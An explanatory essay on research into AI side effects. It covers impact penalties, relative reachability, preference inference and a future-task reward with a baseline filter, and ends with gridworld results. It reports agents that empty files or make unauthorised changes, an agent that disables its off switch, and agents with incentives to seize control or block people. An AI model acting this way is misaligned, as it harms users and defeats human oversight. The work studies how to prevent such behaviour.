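# Preserving future tasks and random auxiliary rewards: between impact penalties and preference inference

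## Two remedies for an incomplete reward

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function that scores what happens, and an artificial agent learns to act in whatever way brings the highest total score. Anything the function leaves out has no effect on that score. Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase of water stands on the shortest path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably walk straight through the vase, because going around it takes a little longer and breaking it doesn't lower the score.

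*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses this example to state the side effects problem. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalise breaking it, but the robot might also short out a socket or gouge the walls, and no designer will think of every possible harm. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment in effect gives the rest no weight, so an agent that optimises it may do great damage for a tiny gain on the task. The paper notes that this resembles the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI of how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged.

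The *specified reward* is the one the designer wrote down. The *true reward* would capture everything the designer wants, including unbroken vases, but the agent does not know it. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) split a reward into a task part and an environment part, and attribute most of the trouble to the environment part. Designers build an agent for a task, so they tend to get that part roughly right, but the environment part has to cover everything else. Lindner and colleagues also consider only damage that would remain even if the agent had the best possible policy for the specified reward. This excludes a robot that bumps the vase because it is still learning to walk, since more training may fix that but will not fix a reward that omits the vase.

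The agents now in wide use are language models that take instructions in words, and those instructions can be as incomplete as a reward function. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarm-Bench*, describe a coding agent told to append one file to another with a script that would not add the same material twice if run again. The agent met that condition by emptying the source file, which nobody had asked it to change. Leading agents completed 95% of the benchmark's 150 tasks, but completed only 37% without the harm the test looked for. Chen and colleagues searched for small changes of wording that led weaker agents into harm and kept the best cases, so the gap does not measure ordinary use. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) is closer to daily work, with 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, though each of these also contains a trap. Across 11 models, agents made changes the user had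 not authorised in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. When the request was unambiguous, they did so in 4.1% of the runs that met the goal.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, connect this worry about tool-using agents to older reinforcement learning work on reversibility and on penalties for making states unreachable, and that older work supplies the definitions.

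### The formal setting

A *Markov decision process* describes an environment by a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $p(s'\mid s,a)$, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The transition function gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less, so a reward $k$ steps away has weight $\gamma^k$. One can also read $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues for another step.

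The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the most discounted reward that any policy can expect from state $s$. The action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same quantity for an agent that takes action $a$ now and acts optimally afterwards:

$$V^*(s)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r(s_k,a_k)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big],\qquad Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s').$$

Suppose the far side of the room is four steps away in a straight line and six by the detour, and the vase is on the first square of the straight path. The specified reward is 1 on arrival, which ends the episode, and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$. Stepping forward then has the action value $0.9^3\approx 0.73$ and stepping aside has $0.9^5\approx 0.59$, so the agent steps forward and breaks the vase. If the true reward also subtracts 1 for a broken vase, stepping forward is worth only about $-0.27$, while the detour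 is still worth 0.59. The agent calculated correctly but chose the worse action because the specified reward leaves out the vase.

### Penalising impact

One remedy leaves the specified reward as it is and subtracts a charge for changing the world. Amodei and colleagues called this an impact regulariser; *impact penalty* is the plainer name. In the form that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave it, the agent receives at each step

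$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\cdot d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'_{t+1}$ is a *baseline* state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the deviation is penalized. Unlike a prohibition, a penalty still allows irreversible acts, which some tasks require. With a well-chosen $\beta$, a robot will break eggs to make an omelette, because the large reward outweighs the penalty, but it won't walk through a vase to save a few seconds.

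The baseline is the state against which the agent's effects are measured. The simplest choice is the starting state, $s'_t=s_0$, which works if only the agent changes the room. If other people change it too, the agent is also penalized for their changes, so it gains by stopping them. This is one form of *interference*, which means departing from the baseline for reasons other than the task.

The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. With this baseline, the agent isn't penalized for changes that would have happened anyway. But Krakovna and colleagues found another fault, which they call offsetting. In their example, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns its reward by taking the vase off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would be broken by now, so an intact vase counts as a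 deviation. The agent can therefore collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty.

The *stepwise inaction baseline* removes the incentive by comparing the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action only. Each action is penalized once, when it happens, and undoing it later doesn't cancel the penalty. However, this baseline can miss delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, it also breaks in the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run both states forward under inaction and compare the two futures.

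Doing nothing is often a poor standard for these methods to assume. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a robot that suddenly stops while holding a heavy box has not behaved passively, and Lindner and colleagues make the same point about a car on a highway. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a car is on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. If the agent's effects are compared with that crash, it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

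The *deviation measure* is a separate choice. An obvious candidate is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state, but that reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, and after one broken vase the next ninety-nine are free. *Relative reachability* avoids this by looking at all states. Let $R(x;y)$ be how reachable state $y$ is from state $x$:

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

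where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps policy $\pi$ needs to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor for reachability. With $\gamma_r=1$ the number of steps does not matter, and $R$ is just the highest probability of ever getting there. The measure is then the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

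In the room with one vase, suppose only the robot's position and whether the vase is whole can vary. Breaking the vase makes every state with a whole vase permanently unreachable. These are about half of all states, so $d_{RR}$ is about one half. Walking around the vase makes no states unreachable, and when $\gamma_r=1$ it adds no penalty, because the robot can always walk back. In the example above, the shortcut was worth 0.14 more than the detour, so even a single penalty with $\beta=0.4$, which comes to about 0.2, makes the robot take the detour without the designer having to mention vases.

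Krakovna and colleagues compared the two measures in a gridworld, a toy environment made of squares, where the agent has to push a box aside to reach its goal. The shortest route jams the box permanently in a corner, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. Both pushes are irreversible in the strict sense, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Agents penalized for the unreachability of the baseline state took the short route under all three baselines, while agents penalized using relative reachability took the longer one.

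The $\max(\cdot,0)$ in the formula means that the agent is penalized only for decreases. Replacing it with an absolute value penalizes any change, including increases. This choice affected behavior in an environment where the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached the goal. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for decreases in reachability disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone. However, Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing every change also hinders improvements.

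A penalty might protect something other than the reachability of states. The penalty in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) protects the agent's ability to optimise a set of other reward functions. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) replaces the penalty with a bonus for remaining able to do later tasks.

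### Inferring what people want

The other remedy tries to fill in the missing part of the reward. People reveal what they want by what they do, and an agent can treat their behaviour as evidence. In Bayesian form,

$$P(\text{reward}\mid\text{evidence})\;\propto\;P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{reward})\,P(\text{reward}),$$

where the left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of each candidate reward function once the evidence is in. The evidence is usually a demonstration, a comparison between options or a correction. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, added a source that costs nobody any effort: the state of the room when the robot arrives. Alice has lived there for some time, the vase stands in an easy place to knock over, and it is whole. Relatively few ways of moving about that room would have spared it, so she probably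 cared about it. The carpet tells the robot much less, because the room would look the same whether or not she liked walking on it. Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), turns this reasoning into a computation. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) puts such leftover states into one formalism with rewards, punishments and corrections, as so many kinds of choice that carry information about what the chooser wants.

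Shah and colleagues built an environment to show a problem with impact penalties. A toy train runs on batteries and stops if it goes ten steps without a fresh one. The true reward depends on both keeping the train running and getting the robot to a purple door, but the specified reward mentions only the door. Putting in a battery uses it up for good, so an agent with a relative reachability penalty treats the act as damage and lets the train stop. The RLSP agent put the battery in. The penalty discouraged irreversible change, as it was defined to do, but in this case people wanted an irreversible change.

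Lindner and colleagues also argue that an impact penalty grows with the size of an effect, which is a poor guide to harm. In a chaotic environment, a robot that merely moves around may change next month's weather, but few people would mind unless the result were a hurricane. If the penalty cannot distinguish those outcomes, a large weight on it stops the robot from doing anything, while a small weight allows real damage.

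Inference has different drawbacks. Shah and colleagues call their own assumptions unrealistic. The agent needs a model of how the world works, since a robot that does not know vases can break learns nothing from seeing an intact one. RLSP also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases, which a programmer has to list beforehand. So a designer who forgot the vase when writing the reward must remember it when writing the list. Listing features is similar to writing a reward, though easier because it requires no judgement about what is good or bad. Krakovna and colleagues objected in the 2018 paper that methods of this kind are not general as long as they rely on such features.

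The agent also needs a model of the human, because $P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{reward})$ depends on how people with given wishes behave. Shah and colleagues assume that Alice is noisily rational, meaning that she nearly always takes the best action when it is much better than the others and acts close to randomly when they are about equal. Real people are also forgetful, misinformed and inconsistent. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) compared inference models with the judgements of human subjects and found little support for the simple rule that what people choose most is what they value most. Richer models of the chooser gave more accurate inferences, but someone still had to build them in. Language models can now infer preferences from a record of past behaviour, though the prompts in *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) still list every possible preference for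 the model to choose from.

The two remedies have more in common than these complaints suggest, because both rest on the idea that the present state of the world may already reflect what people like. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average for this reason, and Shah and colleagues base their inference on it. A penalty applies the idea to all states alike. Relative reachability, for example, gives every state the same weight, $1/|S|$, so it penalizes losing a state with a whole vase no more than losing one where a pebble lies slightly to the left. Inference can distinguish the vase from the pebble only as far as its evidence and its models of the world and of people allow. With either remedy, the designer needs a way to determine which changes matter when the true reward is unknown.

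## Side effects as lost future tasks

People mind a broken vase mostly because they can no longer use it, for example to hold flowers at a dinner party next week. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues built a definition on this idea: a side effect matters because people may want another task done afterwards in the same environment, and the damage can make that task slower or impossible. Training environments usually reset after each episode, which would restore the vase, but in their setting the next task starts from whatever state the last one left behind. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna said that breaking the vase wouldn't matter in a throwaway room that nobody would use again.

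The designer then has to say which tasks might come next, and this may be easier than listing everything that could go wrong. Krakovna and colleagues make about the simplest assumption possible, that the next task could be to reach any state. They consider only two tasks, the current one and one unknown task after it.

### Building the reward

If the current task stopped now and somebody set a new one, it would be task $i$ with probability $F(i)$, where $F$ is the *task distribution*. Task $i$ has a goal state $g_i$, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching that state and 0 everywhere else. If every state is equally likely to be the goal, $F(i)=1/|S|$.

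How well placed the agent is for task $i$ depends on the *goal distance* $N_i(s)$, the number of steps that the best policy for the task needs to get from the present state $s$ to $g_i$. The value of the task is the expected discount for those steps:

$$V_i^*(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big].$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a goal three steps away is worth about 0.73, and a goal the agent can never reach is worth 0. When chance is involved, the expectation is taken after discounting. If the goal is one step away behind a door that has a 50% chance of being permanently jammed, the expected number of steps is infinite, but the value is $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$.

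To compute these values, the agent has to know how to reach every goal. One reviewer of the paper by Krakovna and colleagues wondered why a designer who had optimal policies for all goals would still struggle to specify a reward. Knowing how to reach every goal doesn't tell you which goal people want, just as a robot may know the way to every room in a house without knowing which room anyone wants it in.

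The *future task reward* averages the values over $F$ and adds two weights:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s).$$

The agent receives this on top of the specified reward. The number $\beta$ sets how much the future task matters compared with the current one. The function $D(s)$ gives the chance that the current task ends in state $s$. It is 1 in a terminal state and $1-\gamma$ in any other state, where $\gamma$ is the probability that the episode continues for another step.

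This $D$ keeps the agent from accumulating more bonus just by taking longer to finish. If the task takes $k$ steps, the discounted bonuses have weights $1-\gamma$, $\gamma(1-\gamma)$ and so on, with a final weight of $\gamma^{k-1}$ on arrival. These weights add up to 1 for any $k$. The agent's total bonus over an episode is therefore $\beta$ times a weighted average of how well it could do future tasks from the states it visited, and this total is at most $\beta$.

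The robot can cross the room in four steps by breaking the vase or in six by walking around it. Without any bonus, the short route is worth 0.73 and the detour 0.59. Suppose four later tasks are equally likely, so that $F(i)=1/4$, and have the following distances from the far side of the room.

| Possible later task | Steps | Value if the vase is whole | Value if it is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the window | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
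| Fetch a book | 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Go to the charger | 4 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Put flowers in the vase | 5 | 0.59 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **0.74** | **0.59** |

To simplify the arithmetic, we can treat the average as constant along each route. The short route is worth $0.73+0.59\beta$ and the detour $0.59+0.74\beta$. With $\beta=0.5$, the robot still breaks the vase, because the short route is worth 1.02 and the detour 0.96. With $\beta=2$, it goes around, because the detour is worth 2.07 and the short route 1.91. The two routes are worth the same when $\beta$ is about 0.94.

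So $\beta$ has to be large enough, but if it is too large, the agent will protect future tasks by never doing the current one. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.3 and 1,000 and, for the exact version of the method, kept the highest one that still let the agent collect its full reward. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna described this as starting with $\beta$ so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent begins to act. She called the procedure ad hoc. If the steps are too big, the designer may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that ignores side effects. She expected that in practice people would tune $\beta$ in simulations close to the intended setting.

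### Returning to the start as the only future task

Older methods rewarded *reversibility*, the ability to return to the starting state. This is the future task reward with a single possible task. If $F(1)=1$ and the goal $g_1$ is the starting state $s_0$, the sum reduces to the expected discount for returning to the start. A uniform $F$ also includes $s_0$ among its goals, so Krakovna and colleagues conclude that their reward penalises everything that a reversibility reward penalises. That is true, although the starting state now has a weight of only $1/|S|$.

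Reversibility works well enough for the vase because the robot can cross the room without doing anything permanent. It fails when the task itself requires a permanent change, as making an omelette does. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for making an omelette, there is one egg in the kitchen, and $\gamma$ is so close to 1 that any task still possible is worth about 1. Under the reversibility reward, leaving the egg alone is worth $\beta$. Breaking it loses the whole bonus, so the robot cooks only if $\beta$ is below 1. Once the egg is broken, the robot has no bonus left to lose, so it will set the kitchen on fire if that saves a few seconds. Raising $\beta$ doesn't help, since above 1 the robot won't cook at all.

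Suppose there are four possible later tasks: baking a cake with the egg, making toast, washing the pan and laying the table. Their average value is 1 before the robot starts, 0.75 once it has used the egg, and 0 if the kitchen burns down. With $\beta=3$, doing nothing is worth 3, a careful omelette is worth $1+2.25=3.25$, and an omelette with a fire is worth 1, so the robot cooks carefully.

A reviewer of Krakovna and colleagues' paper also commented that an agent that might need its eggs for a cake later would never use them for breakfast. In this kitchen, that happens when $\beta$ is above 4. The omelette and the cake still conflict under this method. The value of $\beta$ determines which takes priority, and the rule for choosing $\beta$ always favours the current task.

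### What the reward takes for granted

The construction treats everything people may want later as a state to be reached. This works for many wants, but some depend on the path the agent took as well as the state it ends in. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives the examples of never entering the room and eating an apple after finishing the coffee. Including the history in each state would fix this, but the number of states then grows exponentially with the length of the history. A room with 100 states has a million possible histories of three states each.

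Other harms don't reduce the agent's options. A robot that reads a private letter and puts it back can still do every task it could do before. An article by the Future of Life Institute acknowledged the same limit in relative reachability, the closely related penalty, since people might care about some effects that don't reduce future options. Defining side effects as lost future tasks probably covers most physical damage, but it can't cover everything people mind.

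The uniform $F$ is harder to defend than it looks, because it penalizes every one-way change, including changes that people have been waiting for. It gives whole vases no more weight than broken ones, since the vase is broken in half of all goal states. It discourages breaking the vase only because a robot can break a whole vase later but can't mend a broken one.

The size of the loss also changes oddly as damage accumulates. In a museum example from the reviews of Krakovna and colleagues, one would seem to need a separate future task for every statue to keep a robot from knocking them over. Separate tasks aren't needed if the goals are complete states, since each goal specifies the condition of every statue. But with $\gamma$ close to 1, breaking the first statue makes half of the goals unreachable, breaking the second removes another quarter of the total, and breaking the tenth removes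 less than a thousandth. A reversibility reward penalizes only the first breakage. A uniform $F$ over complete states also penalizes the next few noticeably, but barely penalizes the rest. If each goal concerned only one statue, every breakage would carry the same penalty.

So a lot depends on how the designer describes the world. If a state included the position of every air molecule, the agent could hardly return to any state, and almost all of $F$ would go to differences nobody notices. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna wanted the coarsest description that still captures every difference people care about, perhaps built from features the agent has learned while doing tasks for them. She added that one could also give more likely or more important tasks a larger share of $F$. Both choices depend on human preferences. Krakovna retold Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket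 of water into a swimming pool. People probably wouldn't mind if the water were ordinary, but they might if it were some special kind, and the agent can only tell the cases apart if its states distinguish the two kinds. She doubted that any measure of impact could be useful without information about what people value.

In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri point out that people can assign sensible values to only a small part of the world's practically endless states, and that ignoring the rest could be catastrophic. This favours a uniform $F$, which covers the remaining states without anyone having to examine them. But they object that the method needs an agent that can observe the complete state. For example, a robot that can't see whether the vase in the next room is still standing can't determine how far it is from a goal that includes the vase.

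Krakovna and colleagues also expect that considering single goals is enough to cover combinations of them. They reason that if the robot avoids breaking either of two vases, it can also do a task that involves both, which is right for vases. *Lifeworld Analysis*, a study of how the structure of an environment can simplify what an agent has to do, includes a general result of this kind. If two plans each achieve their goal and finish, neither disturbs the other, and the agent keeps returning to both, then alternating between them achieves both goals.

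The second condition fails in this example. Suppose there are two eggs, and the possible later tasks are making an omelette and making a small cake, each of which needs one egg. If the robot drops an egg, it can still make either dish, so with $F$ split evenly between them, the average value stays at 1 and the robot isn't penalized. But it can no longer make both. If the designer adds "omelette and cake" as a third task with equal weight, dropping an egg lowers the average from 1 to two thirds, which gives the robot a reason to be careful.

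A uniform $F$ over complete states includes such combinations, because a table with both dishes on it is one of the states. It still leaves out sequences such as an omelette on Monday and a cake on Tuesday, if the omelette is gone by Tuesday. No single state contains both, so the sequence counts only if the states record history or $F$ includes series of tasks. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this difficulty by stopping after one future task, but people who share a kitchen with a robot will want many things from it, one after another.

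Finally, $V_i^*$ measures what the agent could do, not what people could do. A robot that pockets the only key to the toolshed can still do every job that needs the tools, even though people no longer can. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) objected that this method and similar ones consider only the agent's own future abilities. A reply in the online discussion of *Avoiding side effects in complex environments* accepted the point and said that the agent must also freely let people use the options it has kept.

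### Counting options

The future task reward resembles an older quantity called *empowerment*, which measures how much influence an agent has over what happens next. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines it as the channel capacity between the agent's actions and what its sensors register later. If the agent can observe the state, this is

$$\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'),$$

where $I(A;S')$ is the mutual information, in bits, between the action and the later state, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. When every action has a certain outcome, the capacity is just the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. Eight outcomes give 3 bits. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the calculation in the same way, as essentially a count of the different next states.

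A count of possible outcomes doesn't show which outcomes are possible. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant. A plate of sushi is moving toward the end of the belt, where someone will eat it. The robot takes the sushi off and puts a vase on the belt instead, and the vase breaks. The robot can now do things with the sushi that would otherwise have become impossible, but it can no longer do anything with the vase. If the two sets of options are equally large, the robot's empowerment hasn't changed, so a penalty for reducing empowerment wouldn't penalize it for breaking the vase.

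The same objection applies to the basic future task reward as long as $F$ is uniform. When outcomes are certain and $\gamma$ is close to 1, each reachable goal adds $1/|S|$ to the sum and each unreachable goal adds nothing, so the sum is also a count of options, divided by the number of states. Swapping two sushi states for two vase states doesn't change it. There are two ways to penalize the swap. The designer can give the vase tasks a larger share of $F$, an adjustment that empowerment doesn't offer. Or the agent can compare its position with a baseline one task at a time, so that a task it gains can't make up for one it loses. Relative reachability does this, and so does the filter that Krakovna and colleagues add to their reward to prevent interference.

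Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed a case in which counting possible histories leads a robot to make a bad choice. A person has one of four goals and three steps in which to reach it, and the robot decides which of two sets of controls will respond. One set consists of seven switches unrelated to any goal. At each step the person can flip one of them or none, which makes $8^3=512$ possible histories, or 9 bits. The other set lets the person reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none, which makes only 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment connects the switches, so the person can't reach any goal.

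If we instead value the person's options by future tasks and spread $F$ over the four goals, the useful controls score higher than the switches. But if $F$ is uniform over complete states, the switches again score higher, because they offer 64 different settings within three steps and the useful controls offer five states.

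## Keeping the agent from protecting tasks against everyone else

The future task reward falls whenever a later task becomes impossible, no matter who is responsible. Suppose a man in a restaurant is about to eat a plate of sushi. Once he has eaten it, nobody can carry it to another table or put it in the fridge, and both tasks have some weight in $F$. A robot with this reward can keep its bonus by taking the plate away from him, even if its own task has nothing to do with food. In a note added to the AXRP interview, Krakovna described a larger version of the problem, in which an agent might gain by taking control of its surroundings because that would stop people from using up options.

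### Defining interference

To pin this behavior down, Krakovna and colleagues introduce a *baseline policy* $\pi'$, a default course of action such as standing still. They assume that the agent should depart from it only for the sake of the current task. That suggests a test. Set the specified reward to zero everywhere, so that the agent receives only the future task reward, and check whether the baseline policy is still the best one available. The total that a policy $\pi$ then earns is its *no-reward value*:

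$$W_\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{\text{aux}}(s_k)\Big].$$

An *interference incentive* exists if some policy has a higher no-reward value than $\pi'$. The agent has no task here, so any extra value must come from meddling.

Their smallest example has two states. In the restaurant version, the plate is full in $x_0$ and empty in $x_1$. Action $a$, standing by, moves the world permanently from $x_0$ to $x_1$, and action $b$, holding the plate back, keeps it in $x_0$. The baseline policy always chooses $a$. Each state is the goal of one possible later task. From $x_0$ the agent can do both tasks, but reaching $x_1$ takes one step, so the values are 1 and $\gamma$. From $x_1$ it can do only the task whose goal is $x_1$, so the values are 0 and 1.

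Both policies start in $x_0$ and collect the same first bonus. After that, the baseline policy spends all its time in $x_1$, while the interfering policy stays in $x_0$. Their remaining bonuses add up to

$$\text{baseline: }\gamma\beta F(1),\qquad \text{interference: }\gamma\beta\big(F(0)+\gamma F(1)\big).$$

The agent therefore gains from interfering when $F(0)>(1-\gamma)F(1)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and equal odds, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.05, so the condition is easily met. For $\beta=1$, the later bonuses are worth about 0.86 with interference and 0.45 without. To remove the incentive through $F$ alone, the designer would have to make the empty-plate task at least ten times as likely as the full-plate task, or a hundred times as likely if $\gamma$ were 0.99. The asymmetry arises because an agent that holds the plate back can still let the man eat one step later, but it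 can never restore eaten sushi.

### A reference agent as a filter

The repair is to stop paying for tasks that would have disappeared anyway. While the real agent works, a simulation runs the baseline policy from the same starting state for the same number of steps. After $T$ steps the agent is in state $s_T$ and the simulated world is in state $s'_T$. Now draw a future task $i$ and imagine two agents setting out to do it, the real one from $s_T$ and a *reference agent* from $s'_T$, both using the best policy for the task. Whichever arrives first waits at the goal, and the reward of 1 comes only when both are there. The value of the task thus depends on the slower of the two:

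$$V_i^*(s_T,s'_T)=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\,N_i(s'_T))}\big].$$

Krakovna and colleagues' first proposition is that this formula satisfies the Bellman equation for the two-agent task. The equation requires the value of a pair of states to equal $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next pair when the real agent acts optimally. In the deterministic case, while both agents are on their way, each step shortens both distances by one, so the larger distance also shrinks by one, which accounts for one factor of $\gamma$. If one agent is already waiting, the larger distance is the other agent's and shrinks in the same way. When both have arrived, the exponent is 0 and the value is 1. The full proof averages this argument over the possible lengths of the two journeys.

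If every action has a certain outcome, the formula becomes

$$V_i^*(s_T,s'_T)=\min\big(V_i^*(s_T),\,V_i^*(s'_T)\big).$$

The agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that the reference agent could still do it in the baseline world. The reference agent let the man eat the sushi, so it can't do any task that needs the sushi, and a robot that grabs the plate gets no credit for keeping those tasks possible. The vase on the robot's path is still whole in the baseline world, so a robot that breaks it loses the part of the bonus that depends on the vase.

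This is almost the relative reachability penalty in another form. For any two numbers, $\min(x,y)=y-\max(y-x,0)$. With a uniform $F$, averaging over all goals gives

$$\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s_T,s'_T)=\sum_i F(i)\,V_i^*(s'_T)\;-\;d_{RR}(s_T;s'_T).$$

The first term on the right depends only on the simulated world, which the agent can't influence, so only the relative reachability term affects its choices. The older penalty still differs from the newer method because it lacked the factor $D(s)$. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, also classes the newer method as a variant of the older one. Krakovna told AXRP that the match reassured her, because she had originally picked relative reachability on intuition and could now derive it from future tasks.

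The second proposition states that in a deterministic world no policy has a higher no-reward value than the baseline. The proof compares the two policies one task and one step at a time. Write $n$ for the agent's distance from the goal and $n'$ for the reference agent's. The larger of the two is at least $n'$, and since $\gamma$ is below 1, a larger exponent gives a smaller number:

$$\gamma^{\max(n,n')}\le\gamma^{n'}.$$

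Summing the left-hand side over all tasks and steps, weighted as in the reward, gives $W_\pi(s_0)$. The same sum over the right-hand side gives $W_{\pi'}(s_0)$, because an agent that follows the baseline is always in the same state as the reference agent. In the restaurant example, holding the plate back now brings later bonuses of about 0.41, compared with 0.45 for standing by, because the full-plate task no longer brings a bonus and the robot that held on to the plate is one step further from the other task.

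The theorem covers only an agent with no task. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that it specifies the best policy in that case but does not rank the others, and an agent with a task has to choose among the others. If one of two routes to the goal knocks the sushi off the belt, the definition doesn't directly determine how the two should compare. Krakovna agreed and called her definition a candidate that was "not quite right".

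### When chance is involved

The last step of the proof fails if the world is random, because two runs of the same policy can then end in different states. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that stands in a room doing nothing. In 10% of cases, a person walks in and knocks over a vase. Krakovna and colleagues want the robot to let the person do so in those cases, and to avoid knocking over the vase itself in the other 90%.

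The formula does not achieve this, because chance events in the real world and the simulated baseline are independent. Suppose a later task needs the vase and is worth 1 if it is possible. If the robot stands by, the vase has a 0.9 probability of surviving in each world, so it survives in both with probability 0.81. If the robot blocks the person, the vase always survives in the real world, which raises the probability to 0.9 and again gives the robot an incentive to block.

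The incentive goes away if the same chance events happen in both worlds. If the person was going to knock over the vase, the reference agent has no vase either, so the agent gains nothing by blocking the person, and both policies are worth 0.9. In a simulator, this means reusing the random seed, the number from which the program generates its chance events. Krakovna and colleagues propose refining their definition this way but see no clear way to do it outside simulations, since nobody can rerun real events with the robot inactive. In 2021, Krakovna still listed the stochastic case as an open problem.

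Lindner and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite, following an argument by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. In a chaotic world, any single baseline history soon differs from the real one in many ways, whatever the agent does. The better an agent predicts consequences, the more of these differences it will count against every action, until it does nothing. Lindner and colleagues would therefore compare how likely each state is given the agent's actions with how likely it is given the baseline's actions, averaging over everything the agent didn't cause. They knew of no method that had tried this.

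In the vase example, blocking the person raises the chance of a whole vase from 0.9 to 1, which counts as a deviation, so the robot has a reason not to do it. But if the robot blocked the person and then broke the vase itself one time in ten, the chance would still be 0.9, because averaging removes the information about who broke the vase along with the noise.

### The gridworld tests of 2020

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in small deterministic gridworlds, where the agent can move in four directions or stay put. In Sushi, a belt carries a dish toward a person who will eat it, and the agent has to reach a goal elsewhere. The fastest route leaves the dish alone, so taking it off the belt requires a detour. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path. In Box, which comes from their earlier paper, the shortest route jams a box in a corner. The two Soko-coin worlds, based on the puzzle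 game Sokoban, contain two or three boxes and as many coins. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each coin, and it can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes into places it can't retrieve them from. Coins disappear once collected, so the task itself requires irreversible acts.

All the agents used Q-learning, a standard method that learns action values by trial and error, and estimated the future task reward from a sample of 10 possible tasks. They learned the baseline from their own experience of staying put, and assumed that staying put would change nothing in states where they had not yet tried it. An exact model of the baseline gave similar results.

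The researchers ran two versions of the method. The exact version computes a separate value for every pair of state and goal, and it needed too much memory to run on the larger Soko-coin world. The learned version uses a universal value function approximator (UVFA), a neural network that takes a state and a goal and estimates how well the agent could get from one to the other. The network was tiny, with a hidden layer of 30 units on each side, and it trained on goals drawn from 100 stored states the agent had visited. For this version, the researchers chose the highest $\beta$ that let the agent earn at least 90% of the full task reward.

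The agents trained for 50,000 episodes in the simpler worlds. On Soko-coin, the exact agents trained for a million episodes and the learned ones for 100,000. The scores below are per-episode averages over the last 1,000 episodes, when the agents no longer explored. They are averaged across 10 random seeds for the exact agents and 50 for the learned ones. The Sushi column counts acts of interference, and the other columns count side effects.

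| Added reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks, baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks, no baseline, learned | 0.64 ± 0.07 | 0.12 ± 0.05 | 0.22 ± 0.06 | 0.53 ± 0.09 | 1.04 ± 0.12 |
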